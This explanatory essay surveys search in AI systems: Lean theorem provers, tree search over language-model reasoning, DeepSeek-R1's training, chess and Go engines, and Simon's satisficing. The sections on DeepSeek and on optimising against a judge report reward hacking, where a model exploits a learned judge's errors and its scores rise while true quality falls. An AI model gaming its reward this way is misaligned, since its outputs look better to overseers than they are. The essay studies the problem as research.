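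Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, kept tree search. It uses a model with over 200 billion parameters to suggest tactics and estimate values. An outer loop writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas and translates them into Lean for the tree search to prove. If the search fails to prove some of them, the loop revises the list and tries again. During the search, Aristotle can also try to prove the negation of a goal, which lets it abandon false lemmas early.

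Aristotle and Seed-Prover each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Both designs use ordinary-language reasoning and reusable lemmas. Harmonic noted that the lead on other benchmarks had alternated between step-by-step and whole-proof systems for two years.

Step-by-step and whole-proof programs are hard to compare directly because their work is measured in different units. In a table that Ren and colleagues compiled, the step-by-step program BFS-Prover, which has 7 billion parameters, solved 70.8% of miniF2F's test problems with a budget of up to about 2.5 million generated steps. A version of the whole-proof program Kimina-Prover with the same number of parameters solved the same share with 1,024 proofs, but one whole proof can contain many steps and a long stretch of reasoning.

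Recent work narrows the difference further. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an open program built on AlphaProof's design with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It solved 79.9% of the same benchmark with 32 searches per problem, compared with 76.6% for a whole-proof model of the same size with 32 attempts. The comparison didn't match the two for computation, and the tree-search program also used a separate 8-billion-parameter model to pick useful library theorems. As the tree-search program trained, its proofs needed fewer search decisions, but each action contained more of the proof.

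Whole-proof systems still search in Newell and Simon's sense, since they generate candidates, test them and use the results to choose what to generate next. But they don't keep a tree of proof states with a value for each. ByteDance's separate geometry program illustrates one reason to omit the values. Its developers trained a value network but found that its large errors could harm performance in extensive searches, so they kept the search and used only the policy. Hamrick and colleagues had seen larger searches fail in a similar way with MuZero.

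### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

The best evidence on whether research problems need tree search comes from AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises Lean code. It resolved nine of a set of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the full version can call AlphaProof as a tool. 故渊 (2026), in *谷歌 AI 框架 AlphaProof Nexus 攻克 2 道悬置 56 年数学难题*, gives results for four versions: a basic one, one with AlphaProof, one that evolves new attempts from earlier ones, and the full system, which combines both additions.

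The basic version, which only alternates between writing Lean code and checking it, also solved all nine, but at greater cost on the hardest. AlphaProof's tree search was therefore not necessary for these results, though it may have made some of them cheaper. DeepMind compared the versions only on statements that the full system had already resolved, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the basic version would have found the same nine among all 353.

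General language models have also overtaken AlphaProof's benchmark scores. *Eureka* (2026) describes a service that proved 670 of 672 Putnam problems with an open model that had no special training for the task. AlphaProof solved 56.1% of its Putnam test set with 500 TPU-days per problem. Solutions to past Putnam problems are widely available in ordinary language, which may have helped the newer model, but the gap is very large.

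Aristotle's published design includes tree search. Aristotle found and checked the first proofs of some of the results in *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026), a number theory paper. It also formalised several proofs of Erdős problems that the language model GPT-5.2 Pro had produced, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Neither paper establishes how much the tree search contributed. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system of cooperating language-model agents formalised the main theorems of two research papers on which Aristotle had failed after tens of hours.

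Tree search is not known to have contributed to the most famous proofs of the year. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes months of repeated work that Alpöge guided. Neither account explains how the models chose which lines of argument to pursue.

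### What an exact checker changes

Formal proof fits Simon's division of outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, because any valid proof establishes the theorem. AlphaProof's value estimates favour short proofs, but it stops at the first proof it finds and does not need to show that no shorter one exists.

The checker also limits the harm from a bad estimate. AlphaProof wastes time if it overrates a hopeless goal, and it may run out of time before finding the proof if it underrates the goal that matters, but neither mistake can make Lean accept a false theorem. KataGo has no such protection, because it has to play a move even when its evaluation is wrong, and an opponent can then exploit the error.

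Formal checking helped Aristotle correct a mistake on problem 4 of the 2025 IMO. An informal draft confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point, so the argument failed. Aristotle repaired it while translating it into Lean.

An exact checker also keeps false results out of training. KataGo's self-play games seemed to confirm its mistake about rings, whereas AlphaProof learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean verified. However, AlphaProof discards its failed attempts, so it learns nothing from a kind of theorem that it never proves. It can still have blind spots, but they lead to missing proofs rather than false ones. Aristotle's value training also includes goals that it disproved, or failed to prove after much effort, so it learns something about where not to search.

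### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A translator who forgets this can turn a true theorem into a false one, or a hard problem into an easy one. A mistranslation can also make the assumptions contradictory, so that every conclusion follows from them. DeepMind had to correct such errors in miniF2F before testing AlphaProof.

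A prover accepts any valid proof, so if a mistake has made a statement easy, it will prove the statement as written. It can also help expose mistakes. Aristotle found four false exercises in a Lean version of a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao and gave a counterexample to each. *Euclean* (2026) reports a test of 100 machine-translated geometry problems in which Aristotle proved 25 sound statements and left 19 undecided, which implies that the other 56 were false or trivial as written.

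The gap matters in research too. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine statements from seven Erdős problems, but this unambiguously settled only four of the problems. In one of the others, the word "density" has several meanings. The program disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third. All the proofs were correct, but people still had to decide which question each one answered.

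Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoided most of this difficulty because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that many experts had examined. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to check by reading. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes how the Lean community confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement without an altered definition or an extra axiom. Lean's own kernel has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, so they also ran the proof through several independently written kernels. A person still has to read any new Lean statement and judge whether it matches the intended problem.

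## Search in language model reasoning

Most reasoning takes place in ordinary language, where no program like Lean can check the steps. Researchers have tried to guide language models through such reasoning with tree search, which AlphaZero uses in games. This method worked well on puzzles and school mathematics, but one leading laboratory found that it didn't scale and instead trained a model to write one long chain of reasoning.

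### Moves, continuations and tests

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, typically choosing from about 100,000 tokens. If each token counted as a move, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence, compared with about 10³¹ sequences of 20 plies in chess. The model's probabilities rule out most of the token sequences as nonsense, much as a policy network rules out bad moves. But a single token is also too small to evaluate, since the word "therefore" doesn't show whether an argument will succeed.

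*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed searching over larger units, called thoughts. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several different ones, and big enough for someone to judge whether it helps. It might be one equation in an arithmetic puzzle, or a whole plan in a writing task.

The hardest problem is the lack of an exact test for a finished answer. A chess search can reach checkmate, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. A mathematics problem with a known numerical answer also provides a test during training, though a wrong argument can produce the right number. But a new question usually has no known answer to compare with, and an essay or a business plan has no single right answer. The program then has to estimate how good its answer is, even after it has finished a line of reasoning.

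### Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues based their framework on Newell and Simon's account of problem solving as heuristic search. In it, the language model proposes and evaluates the next steps, and an ordinary search algorithm selects which to pursue.

Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The search works as follows:

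1. GPT-4 proposes possible first equations. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. GPT-4 rates each set of remaining numbers three times, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. The program keeps the five best sets and repeats the process until one number is left.

This solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games. When GPT-4 wrote a single chain of equations, it solved 4%, and about 60% of these chains went wrong at the first equation.

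The tree search used much more computation than a single chain. For a fairer comparison, Yao and colleagues generated 100 chains per game and counted a game as solved if any of them was right. This raised the chains' success rate to 49%, still well below the tree search's 74%.

A simple program can solve the puzzle without a clever search, because there are at most 3,888 ways to combine four numbers in three steps and it can check them all instantly. The experiment shows that a language model can guide a search, at least if the model is good enough. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same method solved only 19% of the games.

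A harder test on small crosswords showed that GPT-4's evaluations were unreliable. The program abandoned a branch when GPT-4 rated one of the remaining clues as impossible to fill, and it solved 4 of 20 puzzles. This is forward pruning, which risks discarding correct branches, as it does in Stockfish, and some of the abandoned branches were correct. For example, GPT-4 rejected "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found three solutions it had previously missed, but it did worse overall.

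### Training a judge

Researchers can train a separate model, called a reward model, to score a general model's answers instead of having the general model evaluate its own work. An outcome reward model scores complete answers, while a process reward model scores each step.

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n complete answers and the program returns the one the judge scores highest. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The model solved 82.6% of MATH, a set of competition problems, when it wrote one answer per problem, and 88.4% when a judge with 72 billion parameters chose among eight answers.

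rStar-Math itself, a Microsoft system, uses MCTS with a process reward model. Each step consists of a piece of reasoning and matching Python code, and the program discards the step if the code doesn't run. (Code that runs can still contain a wrong argument.) During training, each line that reaches the right answer adds 1 to the score of every step on it, and each line that reaches a wrong answer subtracts 1.

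Guan and colleagues found these scores good enough to separate helpful steps from harmful ones, but too noisy to rank two good steps. They therefore trained the judge only to pick the better step in a pair, where one step had a high score and led to a right answer, and the other had a low score and led to a wrong one. They repeated the search and the training for four rounds, using 747,000 problems.

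The base model solved 58.8% of the MATH problems, and the complete system solved 90.0% by searching for 64 solutions to each. The final model solved 78.4% without search, so training accounts for about 20 points of the gain and search during the test for about 12. The training examples also came from tree search, so this result resembles Hamrick and colleagues' finding that search helped MuZero most by improving its training.

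With eight solutions per problem, tree search with the step-by-step judge reached 89.4%, while best-of-n sampling from the same final model with a judge of complete answers reached 82.6%. On the harder AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, tree search reached 50.0% and best-of-n sampling reached 26.7%, with 16 solutions per problem. Because both the judge and the search method differed, these comparisons don't show how much each contributed.

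### Why tree search didn't scale for DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both process reward models and MCTS while developing its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them among its unsuccessful attempts.

The paper gives three problems with process reward models:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels take too much work.
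- A model trained against a learned judge ends up exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the judge takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek found such judges useful for choosing among finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

DeepSeek modeled its use of MCTS on AlphaZero. The program searched for answers guided by a value model, and DeepSeek then trained both the language model and the value model on the results. Because the number of possible continuations was so large, the developers had to limit how many the program could explore from each node, and the search could then get stuck on the best of a poor selection. The value model was also hard to train. For both reasons, DeepSeek couldn't get AlphaZero's loop of search and training to work well.

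The paper adds that these failures don't show that the methods can't work, and other results support this. rStar-Math succeeded with small models, and *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that adding MCTS to the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model set a record for that size on mathematics benchmarks, with 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours. Both used mathematics problems with known answers. DeepSeek's result is therefore better evidence about what was worth doing in a large training run than about what is possible.

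### One long chain of reasoning

DeepSeek used a much simpler alternative for R1-Zero, the first version. The model wrote a chain of reasoning followed by an answer, and a program scored only the answer and the format, not the individual reasoning steps. The program compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran code against tests.

The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training compared them with one another. An attempt with reward r received the score

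A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose 4 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work, went back and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this. The final R1 model used more reasoning on harder problems. On a set of contest problems, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

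Many short attempts work much less well than one long chain of reasoning. GPT-4o, which answered without such a chain, solved 9.3% of the AIME problems on average, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised this only to 13.4%. R1 solved 79.8% with a single attempt. Taking the most common of 64 answers also helped R1, raising its accuracy to 86.7%. At least one of the 64 was right for 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect method of choosing among them would have added another 3.3 points.

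### Whether the chain is a search

A language model can learn to write out a search. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a target number that varies. They trained one small model on 500,000 correct solutions and another on written records of simple search programs attempting the same problems, including wrong turns and backtracking. Only 57% of these records ended in a solution, yet the model trained on them solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the model trained only on correct solutions.

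A model that learns from search records can also copy their flaws. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that a model trained this way learned an inefficient search strategy and wrote far more than necessary. Training on a mixture of 32 strategies improved the model.

R1 instead developed its habits through trial and error, and they are less orderly. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) gave reasoning models tasks with a clear set of steps and used a program to check their reasoning chains. In one Game of 24 problem, a model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found a solution. Another model returned to the same two failed ideas about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. Models also skipped parts of the problem or backtracked to the wrong place.

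Lu and colleagues argue that such wandering can go unnoticed on easy problems. In their simplified example, a problem requires d yes-or-no decisions and has m solutions. If the model has a probability q of not overlooking the right branch at each decision, its chance of finding a solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9 and 10 solutions, the chance is 99% at 10 decisions, 77% at 20 and 15% at 40. A benchmark of short problems would make this model look almost perfect. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but solutions that share early steps will often be missed together, so performance could start to fall sooner.

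By this standard, Stockfish wanders too, since it skips most branches and sometimes misses the right one. The calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to overlook the right branch at every decision, but a good heuristic overlooks it much less often than a useless one. The chains clearly lack bookkeeping. A chess engine can look up positions it has already analysed, while a language model has only its own earlier text, which these models often failed to use.

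Language models can also search without using words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its internal state through the same layers many times before answering. On multiple-choice questions, its probabilities first spread over several answers and then concentrated on one. In 32% of cases it later dropped that answer, which improved its accuracy. When the researchers replaced the wrong answers with implausible ones, the model explored for about half as long.

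The leading models of 2026 still vary in how they organise their reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reconstructed models' reasoning chains on MATH problems as trees, adding a new node each time a model returned to an earlier stage. The models spent similar shares of their reasoning on planning, exploring and checking, but OpenAI's Astra wrote much shorter chains and had the most compact trees. Astra may be better at choosing what to examine, but it may also need little search on MATH, which is easy for current models.

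Like the whole-proof systems, a model that writes such a chain is searching in Newell and Simon's sense. The chain is not guaranteed to cover the alternatives, and the model has to learn when to backtrack.

### Both kinds of search in one chess model

Chess lets researchers test written search and tree search with the same model. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on board games written as text. Given a chess position, the model lists the legal moves, estimates the chance of winning after each one, and can write out the position after a move. It learned its estimates from Stockfish's evaluations.

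In external search, a separate program runs MCTS and calls the model for each new position. The model supplies both the rules and the estimates, as in MuZero, but it writes out the actual board instead of using a hidden state. The table gives the results.

| Search | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 visits | 2988 |
| 500 visits | 3131 |
| 2,000 visits | 3209 |

For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on small minimax trees written as text. The model then wrote such a tree and chose a move in one response. In one position, its first estimates favoured a move to d6, but its tree led it to the only winning move, a capture on g6. It played better with larger trees, up to four moves wide and two plies deep.

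Both kinds of search therefore help, but the experiment doesn't show which is better for the same amount of computation. The external search could call the model thousands of times, while the internal search had to fit into a single text. The researchers also stopped the internal-search games once one side was far ahead, because the model sometimes failed to finish won games.

The result suggests that tree search suits language models well when they have reliable value estimates. Here Stockfish could label as many positions as the researchers wanted. Schultz and colleagues say nobody knows how to build a comparable value function for general conversation, which fits DeepSeek's difficulties with its value model.

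### What happens when a search optimises against a judge

A search that relies on a learned judge looks for answers with high scores. Some of these answers are good, and the judge overrates others. The more answers the search evaluates, the more likely it is to find one that the judge badly overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for true quality and trained smaller judges on its preferences. A language model then wrote n answers, a small judge picked the best, and the large model scored the choice. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true quality over a single answer was close to

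R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the answers chosen by best-of-n sampling differ from the model's ordinary ones. If an answer outscores a share u of ordinary answers, best-of-n sampling is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to produce it as a single draw is. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers, so it depends only on n.

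The constant α reflects how much the judge helps at first, and β reflects how quickly it starts to mislead. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration.

| Answers (n) | KL | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

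Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or about 150 answers, and then falls. With 60,000 answers, the result is hardly better than with four. The judge's score keeps rising, so someone who watched only that score wouldn't notice the decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Judges that were larger or trained on more data misled the search less. A larger language model wrote better answers to begin with, but the gap between the judge's score and true quality was about the same.

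Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the search reaches answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Random errors in the judge can't easily explain the fall. If true quality and the judge's errors are both normally distributed with equal variance, about half of any gain in the score is real, so quality still rises, only more slowly than the score.

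These experiments leave out one source of error, since the large model's preferences only approximate what people want. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate judge. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. DeepSeek used no learned judges for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, and in R1's final training stage it used preference judges only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

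Researchers had to train an adversary to expose KataGo's value errors, but best-of-n sampling can run into a learned judge's errors without one. Each extra answer is another chance to hit an error, and the program picks the answer with the highest score, whether or not the score is right. More search helps KataGo somewhat, because it may reach the moves that complete the trap. When a learned judge scores the end of every line of search, nothing corrects its errors, so more search can make the result worse.

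Small searches usually stop before the decline begins. Guan and colleagues, who stopped at 64 solutions, saw their gains slow or level off on three of four benchmarks but reported no decline.

### Many attempts at once

In 2026, tree search over thoughts is still part of the standard teaching. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it with Yao and colleagues' Game of 24 example. But some of the year's best-known results, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, came from running many language models at once.

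How far such parallel work can go depends heavily on how the results are checked. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a valid proof, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each independent attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 1,000 attempts and over 99.99% for 10,000. A proof checker will pick out the valid proof, so extra attempts never make the result worse. Real attempts by the same model are less independent, because they tend to miss the same ideas. Agents that exchange partial results can build on one another's work, but they can also spread one agent's mistake to the rest.

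For a question with a short answer, a program can make many attempts and take the most common answer, as DeepSeek did with R1, though this fails when most attempts make the same mistake. Essays and research plans have no proof checker and no obvious way to count votes, so people or a learned judge must choose among the attempts. With a learned judge, picking from 10,000 attempts may give a worse result than picking from 100.

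## Do these programs satisfice or maximise?

Stockfish plays the move with the highest score, AlphaZero plays the one with the most visits, and best-of-n sampling returns the answer its judge rates highest. In 1955, Simon described choice as taking the first option that is good enough, and none of these methods simply does that. Whether they support his critique of optimisation depends partly on what counts as satisficing.

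### Two ways to satisfice

Simon later used "satisfice" more broadly. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), he described two ways to satisfice. A decision maker can simplify a problem until its best solution is computable, or keep more of the real problem and accept a solution that is good enough. He thought neither way was better in general.

Simon's example of the first was a factory with fluctuating orders. It can change its output and workforce to follow the orders, or produce steadily and hold stock, and both cost money. The cheapest plan is usually very hard to calculate. Simon and three colleagues assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best rule a simple linear one that needed only the average forecast of sales. The rule is optimal for a factory with quadratic costs, but at best satisfactory for a real one.

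Simon and Schaeffer applied this distinction to chess in their 1992 chapter and concluded that both ways lead to satisfactory rather than optimal play. Later engines roughly fit the same scheme.

| Method | Game it searches | How it picks a move | Kind of satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax to a fixed depth | Chess that ends at the depth limit, with estimated results | Exact best move in that shorter game | Optimum for a simplified world |
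| Stockfish | Much the same, with many branches pruned by heuristics | Highest score found | Approximate optimum for a simplified world |
| AlphaZero | The real game, with estimates where each line stops | Most visits | Closer to a satisfactory choice in a realistic world |
| MuZero | A learned model of the game | Visit counts | A mixture of the two |

Fixed-depth minimax is the clearest case. Simon had imagined something like it in 1955, a form of chess in which players receive a payoff every ten moves based on the pieces they have left. A player could plan as far as the next payoff and add an estimate of the position's value at that point. Calculating that value exactly would mean planning beyond that payoff, which the player was trying to avoid.

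AlphaZero is harder to classify. It uses the true rules, but its search doesn't compute the exact optimum of any game, and the most visited move may not have the highest average value. Like fixed-depth minimax, it relies on estimates, so the two differ in degree.

The engines' history is consistent with Simon's view that neither approach is always better. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017 and 2018, and Stockfish later returned to the top using an older kind of search.

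### Taking the highest score

An obvious objection is that a program that compares moves and picks the highest-scoring one is maximising in the ordinary sense, since it has no aspiration level. If it counts as a satisficer only because its scores are estimates, then so does everyone who tries to do their best with imperfect information, and the term no longer distinguishes satisficing from maximising.

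The objection is correct under the 1955 stopping rule. The 1958 chess program stopped at the first move that reached a set value. A program that compares all its candidates can choose a different move, so satisficing and maximising are not just two descriptions of the same behaviour.

Simon's 1955 paper also separates all the alternatives open to a chooser from the smaller set the chooser considers, an idea that fits the engines better. An engine that prunes most moves and takes the best of the rest is maximising over a considered set. In *Simon's bounded rationality*, Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) trace a current line of economic research on "limited consideration" to this idea. An agent can therefore be boundedly rational in Simon's sense without literally satisficing.

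The broader sense from 1978 still excludes some players. A program that reads its moves from a tablebase, or plays Nim by the binary rule, finds a best move in the actual game, so it isn't satisficing in either sense. But outside games, hardly anyone has a complete model of the problem, so the broader sense covers nearly every real decision, and the objection is much stronger there.

An alpha-beta search does literally satisfice when it looks for a reply that refutes a move. It stops at the first reply that is good enough, even if a later one would be stronger. The standard for a refutation also changes as the search finds better alternatives, much like Simon's aspiration level.

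Simon drew a similar distinction from linear programming, a method for planning under fixed limits. To tell whether a plan is feasible, a planner only has to check it against the limits, but finding the best plan means comparing all the feasible ones. Requiring a minimum payoff just adds one more limit to check. Alpha-beta answers many yes-or-no questions of this kind to find one maximum at the top of the tree.

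### When an engine stops thinking

An engine might still satisfice in deciding how long to search, as the chess program Rival seems to do. According to *Timing Moves*, Rival searches until it finds "an acceptable move" or reaches an upper time limit. But it also has a normal time for each move and exceeds it only when more time seems useful, so the standard of acceptability appears to govern its use of extra time.

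Most of the rules for stopping a search depend more on the clock than on how good a move the program has found. In Debian's copy of the source code for the chess engine Crafty, the first of several stopping conditions is that the search has used up its time for the move. Stockfish uses the time available, the move number and other parameters to calculate how long to search.

Some engines also adjust the time during the search. Docs.rs' *rshogi-core 0.2.4*, the documentation of a shogi engine, gives one such factor as

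0.9929 + 1.8519 × (changes of best move / search threads)

With one thread, the factor is about 0.99 if the best move has never changed and 2.84 if the count of changes is one. It depends on how stable the choice is, regardless of how good the move is, so a losing program can reply quickly if it has one clear best move, and a winning program searches longer if it keeps switching between two. The engine has another factor for a falling evaluation, which is closer to an aspiration level because it compares the current evaluation with the expected one.

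MCTS allows a stopping rule that needs no standard for a good enough move. Suppose a program plans 1,000 visits, and after 800 the leading move has 550 and the next has 200. The remaining 200 visits can't close a gap of 350, so the program can stop without affecting its choice. *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search* tested rules that set the search time in advance and rules that change it during the search, in Go and four other games.

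Stopping because a move looks good enough, as a literal satisficer would, is riskier. Some chess programs have an "easy move" rule that lets them make an obvious recapture almost at once. In the forum thread *Time Management and Move Selection*, one programmer advised dropping the rule because the opponent may have left the piece there as part of a deep trap.

An economist could reply that an engine with a good stopping rule is still optimising, once the time it spends searching is taken into account. George Stigler made a similar argument in 1961, when he modelled a used-car buyer as weighing the cost of looking further against the expected gain. Simon answered that this makes the decision harder, because the buyer now has to work out the value of more information as well as the value of each car.

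The engines' rules support Simon here. Stockfish calculates its thinking time with a formula based on the clock and the move number. The formula doesn't calculate what another second of search would gain, although the source code calls its result "optimal". Constants such as 1.8519 presumably come from tuning. Simon allowed that aspiration levels that adapt to experience might, in the long run, match the optimal amount of search. Tuning an engine over many games could bring its rules closer to that, but the engine doesn't have to work out that amount during play.

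### What training optimises

A stronger objection is that AlphaZero and KataGo can play well with little search during games because training, a huge optimisation, has already shaped their networks. This is close to Sutton's argument about computation, and training does optimise something.

But the network learns to predict what happens in self-play, and a position's value in those games can differ greatly from its value under perfect play.

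Suppose a player owns a large ring of stones that the opponent can capture by force. With perfect play the owner loses, so the true value is −1. In self-play, however, the opponent notices the capture only 2% of the time, and the owner wins the other games. The average result is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96

An output of 0.96 is the best possible prediction of the self-play result, but it is almost as far as it could be from the position's true value. More training on the same games would only reinforce the error, and search can correct it only by finding the capture.

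Training also averages the error over the positions that self-play reaches. AlphaZero's squared error for one position is at most (1 − (−1))² = 4. If all games are equally long and 0.1% of them contain doubtful rings, misjudging every position in those games adds at most 0.004 to the average error. The same mistake can decide nearly every game against an opponent who always builds a ring.

In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested how a network might make such a mistake. To count a group's liberties, each stone could pass a running total to its neighbours, which add their own liberties and pass on the new total. This works when the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties again. A correct method must track what it has already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity.

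Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly the explanation, but he tied it to convolutional networks, and a transformer later proved vulnerable too. If he is right about the tradeoff, the flaw is an expected result of successfully optimising an average, because the network used its capacity on the positions that mattered most in training. This resembles the factory rule, which is optimal under its assumptions but has no guarantee outside them.

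The adversary that beat KataGo was also optimised, but specifically to beat KataGo. It learned objectively poor moves that win anyway. Simon thought game theory had shown that there is no unambiguous standard of rationality when players try to outguess one another. Go has a clear standard of perfect play, but that standard doesn't determine which move gains most against a particular flawed opponent.

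The objection is right that Simon's examples understated how much training can improve heuristics. His chess players relied on patterns learned through experience, and his programs on rules that people wrote. Systematic training has produced far better heuristics than either. Superhuman play in Go took a great deal of optimisation, but nothing close to computing the best move in every position.

### Errors that no one can see

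One could accept all this and still argue that it hardly matters, because if no person can find an engine's mistakes, people might as well treat it as a perfect player.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has a precise version of this idea. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines two properties, both relative to an observer and within a domain:

- An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict the direction of its errors.
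- An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one the observer can think of.

Neither satisficing nor maximising requires perfection. A superintelligence wouldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should expect to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it can think of any reason for a correction that a person can.

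Chess is the standard example of one player being efficient relative to another. An ordinary player who sees an engine make a strange move should conclude that the move is better than it looks. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that being somewhat stronger isn't enough, since a slightly better player still makes mistakes that the weaker one recognises. The gap must be large enough that the weaker player doubts their own analysis instead. Magnus Carlsen is efficient relative to most players but not relative to Stockfish.

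Yudkowsky's statements differ on whether expert observers can spot flaws in a chess program's play. On the Arbital page, he wrote that people needn't dismiss the possibility that a human has found a better move than the program. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), he made the stronger claim that for years even the smartest human had been unable to see any flaw in machine chess unaided.

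The more cautious version fits the evidence better. In Plaskett's puzzle, Tal found a win that Stockfish 14 still missed at a reported depth of 30, and people can solve most of the Penrose-type puzzles that AlphaZero failed to solve. These are composed positions, and newer engines may handle them better. But in ordinary games, a person who disagrees with Stockfish is almost certainly wrong.

### KataGo as a test

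KataGo fails both parts of the definition. Someone who knows the cyclic attack can predict that KataGo will overrate its chances when it has a large ring of stones, and can often find the simple defence that KataGo misses. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary's estimates were less confident than KataGo's and changed much more slowly during a game.

In positions with large rings of stones, people can predict KataGo's moves better by knowing that it treats those rings as safe than by assuming that it will find the winning move. Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued that explanations such as "it likes moving its queen" no longer helped people predict a chess engine's moves, and that they could do no better than ask which move would lead to a win.

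KataGo's apparent efficiency relative to humans held only in the kinds of position that normally came up in games, and nobody had specified that limit because nobody knew about it. Someone shown a position from the attack in 2019 could have found the saving move without having heard of the attack. So although efficiency is relative to an observer, KataGo can't be defended as having been efficient until a computer discovered the attack in 2022 and changed what observers knew.

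Yudkowsky explains efficiency by comparison with financial markets, and the same comparison suggests why KataGo falls short. Traders who notice an underpriced share profit by buying it, which pushes the price up until the error disappears. Self-play similarly removes weaknesses that are easy to find, as Wang and colleagues point out. But when both players share an error, neither exploits it, just as nobody in a market bets against a mistaken belief that every trader holds.

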